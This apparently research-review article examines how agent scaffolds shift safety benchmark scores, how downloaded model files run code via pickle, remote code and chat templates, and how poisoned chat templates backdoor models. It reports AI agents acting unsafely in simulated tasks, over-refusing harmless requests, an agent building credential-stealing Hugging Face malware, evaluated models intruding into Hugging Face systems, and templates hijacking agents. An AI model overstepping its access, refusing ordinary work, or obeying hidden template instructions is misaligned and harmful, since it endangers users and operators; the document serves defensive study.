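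The six models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2. They answered questions from four benchmarks:

- BBQ has 800 questions about short passages that invite social stereotypes. If the passage doesn't contain the answer, the correct choice is "unknown".
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat a common misconception.
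- The sycophancy test has 500 questions from users who reveal their own views. A sycophantic model picks the answer the user would like.
- XSTest and OR-Bench together supply 500 requests. The model should refuse 125 of them and answer the other 375, which only sound dangerous.

The first three are multiple-choice. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. The plan treated any difference within 2 percentage points as practically equivalent to no change. It needed one large change because the original sycophancy questions turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. Gringras added new questions and kept the old ones as a control.

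The full design produced 62,808 runs. Gringras excluded 2,696, mostly because a different Gemini model had answered the sycophancy questions, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

### Small averages and large exceptions

The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when used directly. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered that rate by 0.8 points, well inside the 2-point margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

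The averages conceal a good deal. The table gives the direct score on each benchmark and the change in percentage points under each scaffold.

| Benchmark | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

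The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless on average because a loss on BBQ and a gain on TruthfulQA nearly cancel out. The BBQ loss came from questions that the passage answers, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Accuracy rose slightly on questions that the passage leaves open. A critic told to look for bias probably pushed the models towards "unknown" even when the passage gave the answer. The benchmark scores these responses as failures, although they reflect excessive caution rather than prejudice.

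A follow-up experiment supports that reading. Gringras ran questions through chains of four model calls that differed only in their instructions. With mild instructions, BBQ accuracy changed by less than 4 points for every model. With aggressive instructions to check for bias, accuracy fell for all six models, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral). Aggressive instructions to check for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score. The wording inside the scaffold therefore mattered more than the number of steps. The wording of the system prompt also mattered for Litvak's email agents.

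Map-reduce's gain on XSTest and OR-Bench is also mixed. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 57.1% of the harmless requests when used directly and 37.1% under map-reduce. But Llama 4's refusals of unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%, which means it failed to refuse 14 more of the 125. Because the test has three harmless requests for every unsafe one, a scaffold can raise the overall score by making a model more willing to answer everything.

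The models' results differed most on sycophancy. On the same questions, switching from direct use to map-reduce lowered the share of independent answers from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and raised it from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. The gap between the two models shrank from 38 points to less than 3, while the average over five models barely changed.

One possible reason is that the models differed in how much information about the user they passed to their workers. Opus included the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions about half the time, and Llama 4 about a quarter of the time. When Opus included them, 18.7% of its final answers were independent, compared with 46.0% when it didn't. For Llama 4 the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. Splitting the task may have made Llama 4 less likely to echo the user's opinions, because its workers often didn't receive them. This is only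 a correlation, though, and the reducer received the user's views in every case.

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explained. The type of scaffold accounted for 0.5% and the choice of benchmark for 15.1%. These figures do not show that scaffolds have little effect. Direct scores ranged from 33.8% to 90.8% across the benchmarks, so the benchmark would explain a large share even if scaffolds did serious damage. The 0.5% figure is also compatible with very large effects in particular cases, such as DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score, which varied by 47.5 points depending on the scaffold.

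### How the answer options went missing

Most of map-reduce's damage was on TruthfulQA and BBQ, and much of it seems to come from how the scaffold handled multiple-choice questions.

A BBQ question might offer two people's names and "unknown" as options. The model that splits the task receives all three, but usually leaves them out of the sub-questions it writes, such as what the passage says and who was responsible. The worker that gets the second sub-question isn't told that "unknown" is an available answer, so it may name somebody. The reducer receives the options, but has to choose among them using answers from workers that weren't given them.

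Gringras traced this in 150 map-reduce runs on three models. The original question contained option markers in 75 runs, but only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers contained them. DeepSeek's rate of biased answers to ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9% under map-reduce.

Gringras tested the explanation by adding the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions this way. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were safe or correct.

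| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together, the models lost 173 good answers under map-reduce and recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. The share of the drop caused by missing options could differ from 60%, because the instruction to consider them may also have helped. The experiment covered only two of the four benchmarks.

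Longer reasoning alone did not cause the problem. When Gringras asked five models to reason step by step without splitting the question, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. Some map-reduce programs also keep the answer options. A version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for agents, gave each worker the original question as well. On 50 BBQ questions, it lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 4 points, compared with 28 for Gringras's own version.

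The 7.3-point drop therefore applies to anyone who runs multiple-choice questions through this map-reduce scaffold. But few users phrase their requests as multiple-choice questions, so the drop is weak evidence that map-reduce makes models less safe on ordinary requests.

### Identical questions with and without options

Gringras then tested how much the format matters on its own by having five models answer 220 questions both with and without answer options. The table includes two controls that don't measure safety, MMLU (a general knowledge test) and the factual questions about AI.

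| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Apart from the AI facts, the format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, and it could change which model ranked first. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in the multiple-choice version, with 57.1% independent answers against 42.1% for Opus 4.6. In the open-ended version, Opus led GPT-5.2 by 75.0% to 60.0%.

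Scoring accounts for an unknown part of these gaps. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open-ended ones and may have been more lenient. A scoring bug also inflated a gap in a side test of agent toolkits. Gringras's scoring program sometimes mistook the pronoun "I" for the letter of an answer, and fixing this reduced the gap between two toolkits from 48 points to 15.

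The format results also complicate the explanation of the map-reduce drop. Models scored higher on BBQ and TruthfulQA without options, yet map-reduce, which took the options away from workers, lowered both scores, so removing the options can't be harmful in itself. The drop more likely comes from the last step, when the reducer has to turn open-ended answers into a choice. This fits with another result, in which scores hardly changed when three workers each saw the whole question and a fourth call combined their answers. The models got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice questions right with or without this arrangement.

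### Reasons for caution

Gringras is the study's only author and built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test, so the prompts and scoring rules might suit Opus. Excluding Opus reduces the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points and makes the two 0.8-point effects statistically insignificant. Opus also had the largest overall drop under map-reduce (15.5 points), which is evidence against a strong bias in its favour. The code is public, but Gringras acknowledges that detecting subtler bias would require an independent replication.

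A larger limitation is that the benchmarks measure bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal of borderline requests, which are stand-ins for the harms that worry people most about agents. The study did not test for deception by the model or help with weapons or cyberattacks. The scaffolds were also simple, with no web access, email or long-term memory.

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that answers to short written scenarios are a poor guide to what an agent will do, because an agent receives long, untidy inputs, acts through tools and has to deal with the results. The argument is mostly conceptual, and the paper describes its evidence as preliminary. If the argument is right, Gringras's reassuring results for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold apply to answering questionnaires and may not carry over to agents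 that act.

### Larger effects when agents do real work

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build a classifier that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said it should catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but meeting both requirements was impossible with the data provided. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model.

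The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. With Opus 4.6, the team scored 35 points lower than the single agent, whereas Gringras's multi-agent scaffold had lowered the same model's overall score by 1.3 points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 59 for Mythos Preview, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. The gaps also differed by task. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

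The two studies used "multi-agent" for different arrangements. Gringras's critic saw a complete answer and had instructions to look for safety problems. Each of the eight programmers was responsible for one part of the program, which is closer to map-reduce. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to attempt a fix when they noticed. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. Having the programmers review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification.

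These results come only from Claude models, and the goals conflicted because a program that missed more patients also cost less. The 35 points are therefore not directly comparable with Gringras's figures. Still, the results show that a scaffold can greatly affect a consequential decision even when the task has no answer options for the scaffold to lose.

A scaffold can also make a model less safe by making it more capable. In *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), agents worked with simulated email, chat and document services, and some tasks tempted them to take unsafe actions, such as forwarding confidential files. Without instructions for using these services, six models in a scaffold called OpenClaw completed at most 8% of ordinary tasks. They took unsafe actions in at most 4% of the safety tests, mainly because they could do so little. With instructions, they completed 39% to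 63% of ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 7% to 23% of the safety tests.

The choice of scaffold sometimes affected safety too. With the same instructions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 23% of safety tests in OpenClaw and 33% in Google's own Gemini CLI. Li and colleagues traced the difference to Gemini CLI's weaker safety checks. In the comparable tests of Claude and GPT models, switching scaffolds changed the rate by 3 percentage points or less.

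### The case for testing each configuration

An operator can't predict how safe a model will be in a particular scaffold from the model's own score and the scaffold's average effect. The scores of Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions on the same questions, and Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on another. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) similarly found that some scientific scaffolds made a model much more likely to fulfil plainly worded harmful requests, while others did not. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the ranking of models by safety can change substantially from one scaffold to another.

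Nobody could test every combination of model, scaffold, tools and prompt, and most scaffolds in Gringras's study made little difference on average. But an operator only has to test the configurations they run. A developer who publishes weights for anyone to use can't foresee most of those configurations, but it can at least state which one its safety scores describe.

An operator can easily find some faults without a benchmark by recording the text sent in each call and checking that it includes the whole request and any safety instructions. In Gringras's scaffolds, the call that split the task and the call that criticized the answer both replaced the original system prompt with their own, so any safety rule in the original prompt would have been missing from those two calls.

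The operator needs to run the same test cases with and without the scaffold, and Lee and colleagues recommend repeating this whenever the model, instructions, tools or coordinating software change. The number of cases limits how small a change the test can detect. Gringras calculates that 500 cases per configuration give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 5.8 points from a score of 90%, and that detecting a 2-point fall with the same reliability would take roughly 3,800.

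## Model files that run code when they are loaded or used

An operator must load a downloaded model to test it, and loading some models runs code written by whoever made the files. That code usually has the same access to the computer as the person or service that loaded the model, so it can read passwords and cloud keys, copy private data or install other software. The model may still answer every question normally, so a test of its refusals would not reveal the problem.

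Model files can run code in three main ways. Weights saved in the pickle file format can run code when a program reads them. A repository may contain Python files, called remote code, that run if the user turns on a setting to allow them. A chat template can run system commands if the engine processes it without a sandbox to restrict what the template can do.

| Route | When the code runs | What should prevent it |
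|---|---|---|
| Pickle | When a program reads the weights | A format that stores only numbers, or a restricted reader |
| Remote code | While the library sets up the model | A permission setting that is off by default |
| Chat template | When the engine uses the template to format text | A sandbox |

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examined five platforms and found around 45,000 repositories that run code during loading. Most are probably not malicious, because a developer with a new kind of model often needs custom code to run it. But the study found weak defensive coding in most of the repositories, so an attacker could still exploit an honest developer's code.

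### Pickle files and safetensors

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can make Python import a function and call it with particular inputs. In an ordinary model file, the function might create an array and fill it with weights, but a malicious file might call one that runs a system command. Python follows the instructions as it reads the file, so the command runs before the user can inspect the result.

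PyTorch, the library most developers use to train models, saves weights with pickle by default. It also has a restricted reader, which accepts only the kinds of object that weights need. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used this reader unless the programmer turns it off. But in April 2025 a vulnerability report showed that a crafted file could run code even with the restriction on, as Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* recounts. The flaw had a severity of 9.8 out of 10 on the standard scale, which reflects how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do, but not how likely an attack is.

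Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, contains no instructions for a program to execute. The file begins with a short description of each array (its name, number type, shape and position in the file), and the rest is numbers. The software that reads the file could still have a bug, but loading the file doesn't normally run code from it. GGUF also stores weights as plain data, although it carries a chat template too.

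Safetensors has not replaced pickle everywhere. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* reports limited adoption and a tension between security and ease of use. Its figure of 45,000 covers five platforms and is not a count of pickle files, so it doesn't show how much of Hugging Face still depends on pickle.

An operator also can't tell whether a repository is safe from the format of its weights. A repository with safetensors files can also contain malicious Python code or a malicious template. If it holds the same weights in both safetensors and pickle formats, the user is protected from the pickle version only if the program opens the safetensors version.

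### What scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with several tools, including ClamAV, an antivirus program; PickleScan, which looks for suspicious instructions in pickle files; and Protect AI's Guardian. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* says the platform has made significant advances but concludes that these tools are not enough by themselves. The other platforms had no comparable protection.

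People have been uploading malicious models to Hugging Face for years. In early 2024, the security company JFrog found roughly 100 models that performed hidden actions when users loaded them, according to l33tdawg (2024), a repost of an Ars Technica article. Hugging Face had detected none of them. JFrog considered 10 "truly malicious", and most of the rest appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. One model opened a connection that let a remote machine send commands to the user's computer.

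The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face contained hundreds of malicious models that could run code. That total depends heavily on whether harmless demonstrations count, so it doesn't show how fast the problem grew. The platform holds more than a million models, so even several hundred would be a tiny share. An operator's risk depends more on how likely people are to find and trust the malicious ones.

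A scanner that looks for known dangerous functions can miss one that isn't on its list. Malicious code can also check whether it is running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts use to run suspicious files safely, and do nothing harmful if it is. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* found that most of the malicious code it identified checked for common virtual machines such as VMware. Legitimate software sometimes makes the same checks, so they suggest that code is malicious but don't prove it.

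Attackers can also persuade users to run malicious code themselves, without changing the weights. Pluto Security describes a repository that the security company HiddenLayer discovered in 2026. Users had to start a script by hand, which then installed software that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a repository is safe, although the download count doesn't measure how many people ran the script.

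### Remote code and the setting that should block it

Hugging Face's Transformers library includes code for common types of language model. If a developer invents a new type, they can put the necessary Python files in the model's repository and give their location in the configuration file. Transformers should run these files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting.

The setting only records the user's decision and doesn't inspect the code or limit what it can do. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* found widespread confusion in developers' discussions of such settings. In 2026, researchers reported several flaws that let code run without the user's permission.

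Pluto Security found a flaw in Transformers that let an attacker run code through a model's configuration file, and publicly disclosed it on 4 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026). A configuration file normally lists facts about a model, such as the size of its vocabulary. Transformers copied nearly everything in the file into an internal object, including a private setting that chose the software for computing attention. An attacker could use that setting to name a package on Hugging Face. Transformers would then download and run the package without warning the user, whatever the value of `trust_remote_code`.

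The attack worked only if the user had also installed an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the affected Transformers versions over 27 weeks, but about 1.7 million downloads of kernels. The kernels figure is a better rough guide to how many installations were exposed, though both figures include repeated and automated downloads. Pluto Security argues that the risk was concentrated among valuable targets, because companies running models on GPUs were especially likely to have kernels. Its report describes no real attack that used the flaw. Pluto Security proposed a severity rating of 9.6, which Hugging Face reduced to 7.8.

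Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March, nine days after Pluto Security reported the flaw. The release notes mentioned a security problem only briefly, among routine changes, and the public vulnerability record did not appear for another 81 days. An operator who waits for such records before updating would have stayed exposed until then. At that point, about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads were still of affected versions.

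The fix blocks two private settings by name and requires the user's permission for any kernel package outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would prefer a list of the settings a configuration file is allowed to change. A list of forbidden settings protects only against dangers the developers have anticipated.

A second Transformers flaw, described in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946 · Hugging Face · Huggingface/Transformers* (2026), affected a model type called LightGlue. A LightGlue model's configuration file could set its own value for `trust_remote_code`, and Transformers used that value for part of the loading process. A line in the downloaded file could therefore override a user's refusal to run remote code.

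### The Diffusers flaws

The same setting failed in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Zaban and Shani (2026) found two of the three flaws, and another researcher, Vancir, reported the third. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, about three months before Zaban and Shani published the details in *FaceHugger* on 27 July.

All three arose because Diffusers checked for custom code at one stage of loading and decided which code to run at a later stage. If the later stage found code that the earlier check had missed, Diffusers ran it without permission.

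In the first case, the check and the loader handled file names differently, so the check ignored a file that the loader treated as custom code. The model still worked normally after the hidden code ran, and the extra file was the only sign of it.

The second flaw was that Diffusers downloaded the configuration file, checked it, and then downloaded the rest of the repository in a separate request. Someone who controlled the repository could add malicious code between the two requests. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only on users who did not already have the files.

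The risk from a single change to the repository therefore depends on how often people download it. The expected number of victims is the number of new downloads per second multiplied by 0.3. If new downloads happen at random times, one change would have about a 0.35% chance of affecting anyone at 1,000 downloads a day, and about a 29% chance at 100,000. An attacker with control of a popular repository could repeat the change until it worked.

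The third flaw let code bypass the check in several ways. If a user took a model from one repository and custom code from another, Diffusers looked for the code in the wrong repository's list of files. If the model was already on the user's disk, Diffusers skipped the check. According to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), code could run even if the user had set `trust_remote_code` to false.

Hugging Face fixed all three bugs by moving the check to the point where Diffusers loads the code. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes security executive Jeremy Powell, who recommends "unglamorous" defences such as limiting outgoing connections and protecting credentials. These can reduce the damage from undiscovered flaws.

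Zaban and Shani also reported a similar timing problem in Transformers. After a user read a repository's code and gave permission to run it, Transformers could in some cases download and run a newer version instead. It would print a warning, but a user who trusts the developer might ignore it. Users can avoid the problem by specifying the exact version they reviewed.

### Chat templates without a sandbox

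A chat template needs only simple operations to lay out a conversation. But Jinja2, which renders the template, runs inside Python, where objects link to the classes and modules that define them. Without restrictions, a template can follow those links to functions that open files or run system commands.

A sandbox checks what the template tries to do as it runs. It blocks calls to functions it classes as unsafe and access to Python's internal attributes, but allows ordinary loops, conditions and text. A stricter version also prevents the template from changing the lists of messages it receives.

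llama-cpp-python, the Python interface to llama.cpp, did not use a sandbox in versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71. According to OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024), a malicious template in a GGUF file could therefore run code on the user's computer. The package replaced templates that it recognized as standard ones, but that was little protection, because whoever made the file could write an unusual template. The flaw had a severity of 9.6, and version 0.2.72 fixed it in May 2024.

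Almost two years later, the engine SGLang turned out to have the same kind of flaw in its reranking function, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, published the flaw on 20 April 2026. After an operator loaded a malicious model, its code ran only when a request reached the reranking function. An operator who checked for suspicious activity only during loading could therefore have missed the attack.

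INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) gives the SGLang flaw a severity score of 9.8 because an attacker could gain complete control over the SGLang service. But many operators never use reranking, and the risk was highest for those who exposed it to untrusted networks.

CERT/CC recommended the stricter sandbox, but received no reply from SGLang's maintainers and listed no patch. The project seems to have fixed the problem soon afterwards. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, an AI-generated summary, reports that the project accepted a fix on 29 April and included it in version 0.5.11. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760*, the official vulnerability record, links to the same proposed fix.

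The Hacker News connects both flaws with a less severe one in how vLLM handles templates, which was rated 6.5 and fixed in late 2025. The error probably keeps returning because Jinja2 runs without a sandbox by default. That default is reasonable for an ordinary website, where the site's own developers write the templates, but a downloaded model's template may come from a stranger.

Fixing llama-cpp-python also could not protect other engines, because each has its own code for running templates. A large engine may run templates in several places, and its developers have to use the sandbox in every one. SGLang's flaw was in a specialized function that many of its users would never have tested.

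### An AI agent's malicious models

In November 2026, JFrog found a model built to run code by all three routes. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that on 24 November a new Hugging Face account published what appeared to be a version of Llama 3.2. The model had no working weights, and its files contained code for stealing credentials. The configuration file pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template included code meant to escape its sandbox.

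A user with up-to-date software and default settings should have been safe from all three. Transformers blocks remote code unless the user allows it, PyTorch's restricted reader would have rejected the pickle files, and Transformers' sandbox would have stopped the template. But each protection can be missing. Many legitimate models require remote code, so a user may be used to allowing it, and a server that runs templates with ordinary Jinja2 has no sandbox.

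The malicious code collected passwords and other secrets from the computer's environment and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company that allows its servers to connect to Hugging Face might not notice, because the stolen data would go to a site the servers already use. ThreatRoundup recommends letting these servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads.

Fourteen seconds after the first model was uploaded, its code ran on the machine that had created the model. The code then uploaded data that exposed an API key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and tested the model. The agent was part of a hacking tool called ARTEX and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog did not identify the person directing it.

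Five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. This one had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Its code searched for settings and storage locations that suggested it was targeting a particular model-serving platform. Between the two uploads, the account had uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how software loaded their tokenizers.

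Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of any real victim. The case is therefore better evidence of what attackers will try than of how often they succeed. It also suggests that an agent can quickly vary an attack, which weakens defences that rely on recognizing earlier versions.

AI agents had already exploited Hugging Face's systems in July. Zaban and Shani report that a malicious dataset ran code in the company's data-processing software and gave the intruder access to internal computers. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it was evaluating with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models. The incident shows that a file can endanger the platform that processes it as well as the user who downloads it.

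### Why safe loading does not ensure safe behaviour

A flaw that lets an attacker run code can also affect what a model says, because an attacker who controls the server can replace the weights, edit the template or rewrite replies. The defences described here help to prevent that. Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated environment with no valuable credentials or outside network access, which limits the damage if a permission setting or sandbox fails.

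But a file can load without running any unauthorized code and still contain an unsafe model. Someone could fine-tune a model to comply with dangerous requests and save the new weights as safetensors. The file would contain only numbers, so it would pass a scan for malicious code.

A sandbox can stop a chat template from opening a file or running a command, but it can't stop the template from adding text to the conversation, because templates legitimately insert default system prompts that way. The sandbox treats an instruction to recommend an attacker's website the same as an instruction to be concise, since both are text. A template can also check what the user has written and add the malicious instruction only in certain conversations, without using any ability that a sandbox would normally block.

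A hidden instruction in a chat template can cause harm without the template escaping its sandbox, by leading an agent to misuse a tool it is already authorized to use.

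## Poisoned chat templates in the laboratory: eighteen models, unchanged weights

In July 2025 the security company Pillar Security showed that instructions hidden in a model's chat template could change its behaviour without changing the weights. This is a template backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the conversation contains a particular trigger. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) demonstrated it on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The altered copy handled jokes and general questions normally but added a malicious script when it answered one type of coding request.

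An operator who checked the template on Hugging Face could still have missed the change. A repository often holds several GGUF files, one for each level of quantization. Fogel found that the page showed only the first file's template, so an attacker could put a clean template in that file and an altered one in another. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, loaded bundled templates automatically and did not show them when users searched for models.

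Fogel considered simple chat models less exposed, because engines often supply a standard template for them. Models that call tools, reason or process images usually need a custom template, so an unusual one looks normal. Pillar, which sells a product that detects malicious GGUF files, covered only one model in its demonstration. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) describes how Fogel then worked with researchers at Fujitsu on a much larger test.

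### What the attacker needs

In that study, Fogel and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit the template in a GGUF file with ordinary tools and publish the altered copy. This attacker cannot change the weights or training data, control the victim's computers, intercept requests or exploit a bug in the software that runs templates. Because the altered template does not rely on such a bug, a sandbox would not block it.

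The attacker needs people to download the file and run it in an engine that uses the bundled template. If Ollama replaced that template with one of its own, for example, the backdoor would disappear.

When a user sends a message, the altered template checks the conversation for the trigger. If it finds one, it adds the attacker's instruction to the prompt, usually in the system turn. The user sees only their own message and the reply.

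If the trigger is absent, the altered template produces exactly the same prompt as the clean one. The weights are also the same, so the model computes the same probabilities and its replies contain no evidence of the backdoor. Fogel and colleagues call this dormancy.

A benchmark can therefore reveal the backdoor only if its questions include the trigger. If one in 1,000 ordinary requests contains the trigger, a test of 500 requests has about a 61% chance of never activating the backdoor (0.999 to the power of 500). A more common trigger would affect more users but also be easier to discover. The researchers used short phrases that could plausibly appear in real questions, but did not measure how often people write them.

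### Wrong answers and planted links

In the first experiment, the hidden instruction was to give wrong but believable answers. The 18 models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters and came from seven families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Phi, Cohere's Aya and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, for 36,000 answers in total. The template was either clean or altered, and the trigger was either present or absent. The table gives the accuracy of three models on llama.cpp.

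| Template | Trigger | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Absent | 96.0% | 92.2% | 85.8% |
| Clean | Present | 95.0% | 94.6% | 88.6% |
| Altered | Absent | 95.8% | 92.2% | 86.0% |
| Altered | Present | 7.2% | 9.8% | 2.6% |

These models' accuracy fell sharply only when the altered template and the trigger phrase were used together. Adding the trigger to a clean copy changed accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points, and using the altered template without the trigger changed it by at most 0.2 points, or one question in 500.

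Average accuracy across all 18 models fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the backdoor was active. Llama 3.1 70B got 97.2% of the questions right with a clean template and no trigger, but only 0.2% with the backdoor active. Qwen3 4B was the main exception and still got 67.6% right.

The wrong answers were hard to spot. When the researchers asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, the clean copy answered a priest and the triggered copy answered a doctor. In other examples, the triggered model moved a date by three years or named Sydney as Australia's capital, as fluently and confidently as it gave correct answers.

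In the second experiment, the hidden instruction told models to include a web link chosen by the attacker. The link was visible, hidden from a person reading the reply, or encoded to get past simple filters. Averaged over the 18 models, triggered replies contained the visible link 91% of the time, the hidden link 81% and the encoded link 68%. No model produced the link without both the altered template and the trigger.

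Short summaries of the study give different figures for this experiment. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, an earlier version of the paper, reports success rates above 80%, which is consistent with the average over all three kinds of link. Fogel's account gives a figure of more than 90%, which fits only the visible links. Individual models also varied a lot. Llama 3.1 8B included the visible link 85% of the time but never produced the encoded one in 100 attempts.

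The researchers repeated both experiments on three models using llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The attack worked in every engine, as expected, since all of them used the same altered template. The researchers report that success rates on Ollama, vLLM and SGLang differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. The largest gap between two engines was 12.5 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B, which planted links 54.5% of the time on Ollama and 67% on vLLM.

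### Agents, and defences that miss the template

An agent can act on a hidden instruction directly, whereas a wrong answer does harm only if somebody believes it. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. They also used Agent Security Bench, which includes several defences. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

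| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | Agent Security Bench, not triggered | Agent Security Bench, triggered | Agent Security Bench, triggered, with the most effective type of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% | 17.5% |

Without the trigger, the rate on AgentDojo never exceeded 0.8%. But on Agent Security Bench, gpt-oss-20b did what the attacker wanted in 17.2% of runs with a clean template, so the backdoor can't explain all of its 33.5% rate.

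Without the trigger, the three models' completion rates on ordinary AgentDojo tasks were 3.3 to 7.4 points lower with the altered template than with the clean one. This seems to contradict the claim that the altered template is dormant without its trigger, since both templates should have produced identical text. Fogel and colleagues attribute the difference to variation between runs. That is plausible, because scores rose on some groups of tasks and fell on others, including a 14-point gain for gpt-oss-20b on messaging.

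Qwen3 8B's low AgentDojo figure is not good evidence that it is safer, because it rarely refused the hidden instructions explicitly. The researchers found that in about 46% of the failed attacks, the model's reasoning covered only the user's task and not the hidden instruction. In another 28%, it ran out of tokens while still reasoning and never called a tool. In 15%, it tried to carry out the instruction but got the attacker's account number wrong.

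If all the attacks that failed because of token limits or wrong account numbers had succeeded, the rate would have been about 54%. The comparison was also uneven, because the other two models received a more complete instruction than Qwen did. Fogel and colleagues expect a similar instruction to largely close the gap, but they don't report testing this. An operator still wants a model to keep to the user's task, even if it does so by accident.

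Filters that check incoming messages do not detect a template backdoor because they run before the engine applies the template. At that point the message contains at most a harmless-looking phrase. The template adds the attacker's instruction afterwards.

Defences that add text to the prompt can help somewhat, because the model reads that text alongside the hidden instruction. In Agent Security Bench, telling the model to ignore commands other than the user's cut the attack's success rate for Mistral 8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but made no clear difference for Qwen3 8B. Marking off the user's request with special symbols reduced Mistral's rate only to 78.7%, and adding reminders after tool results reduced it only to 82.0%.

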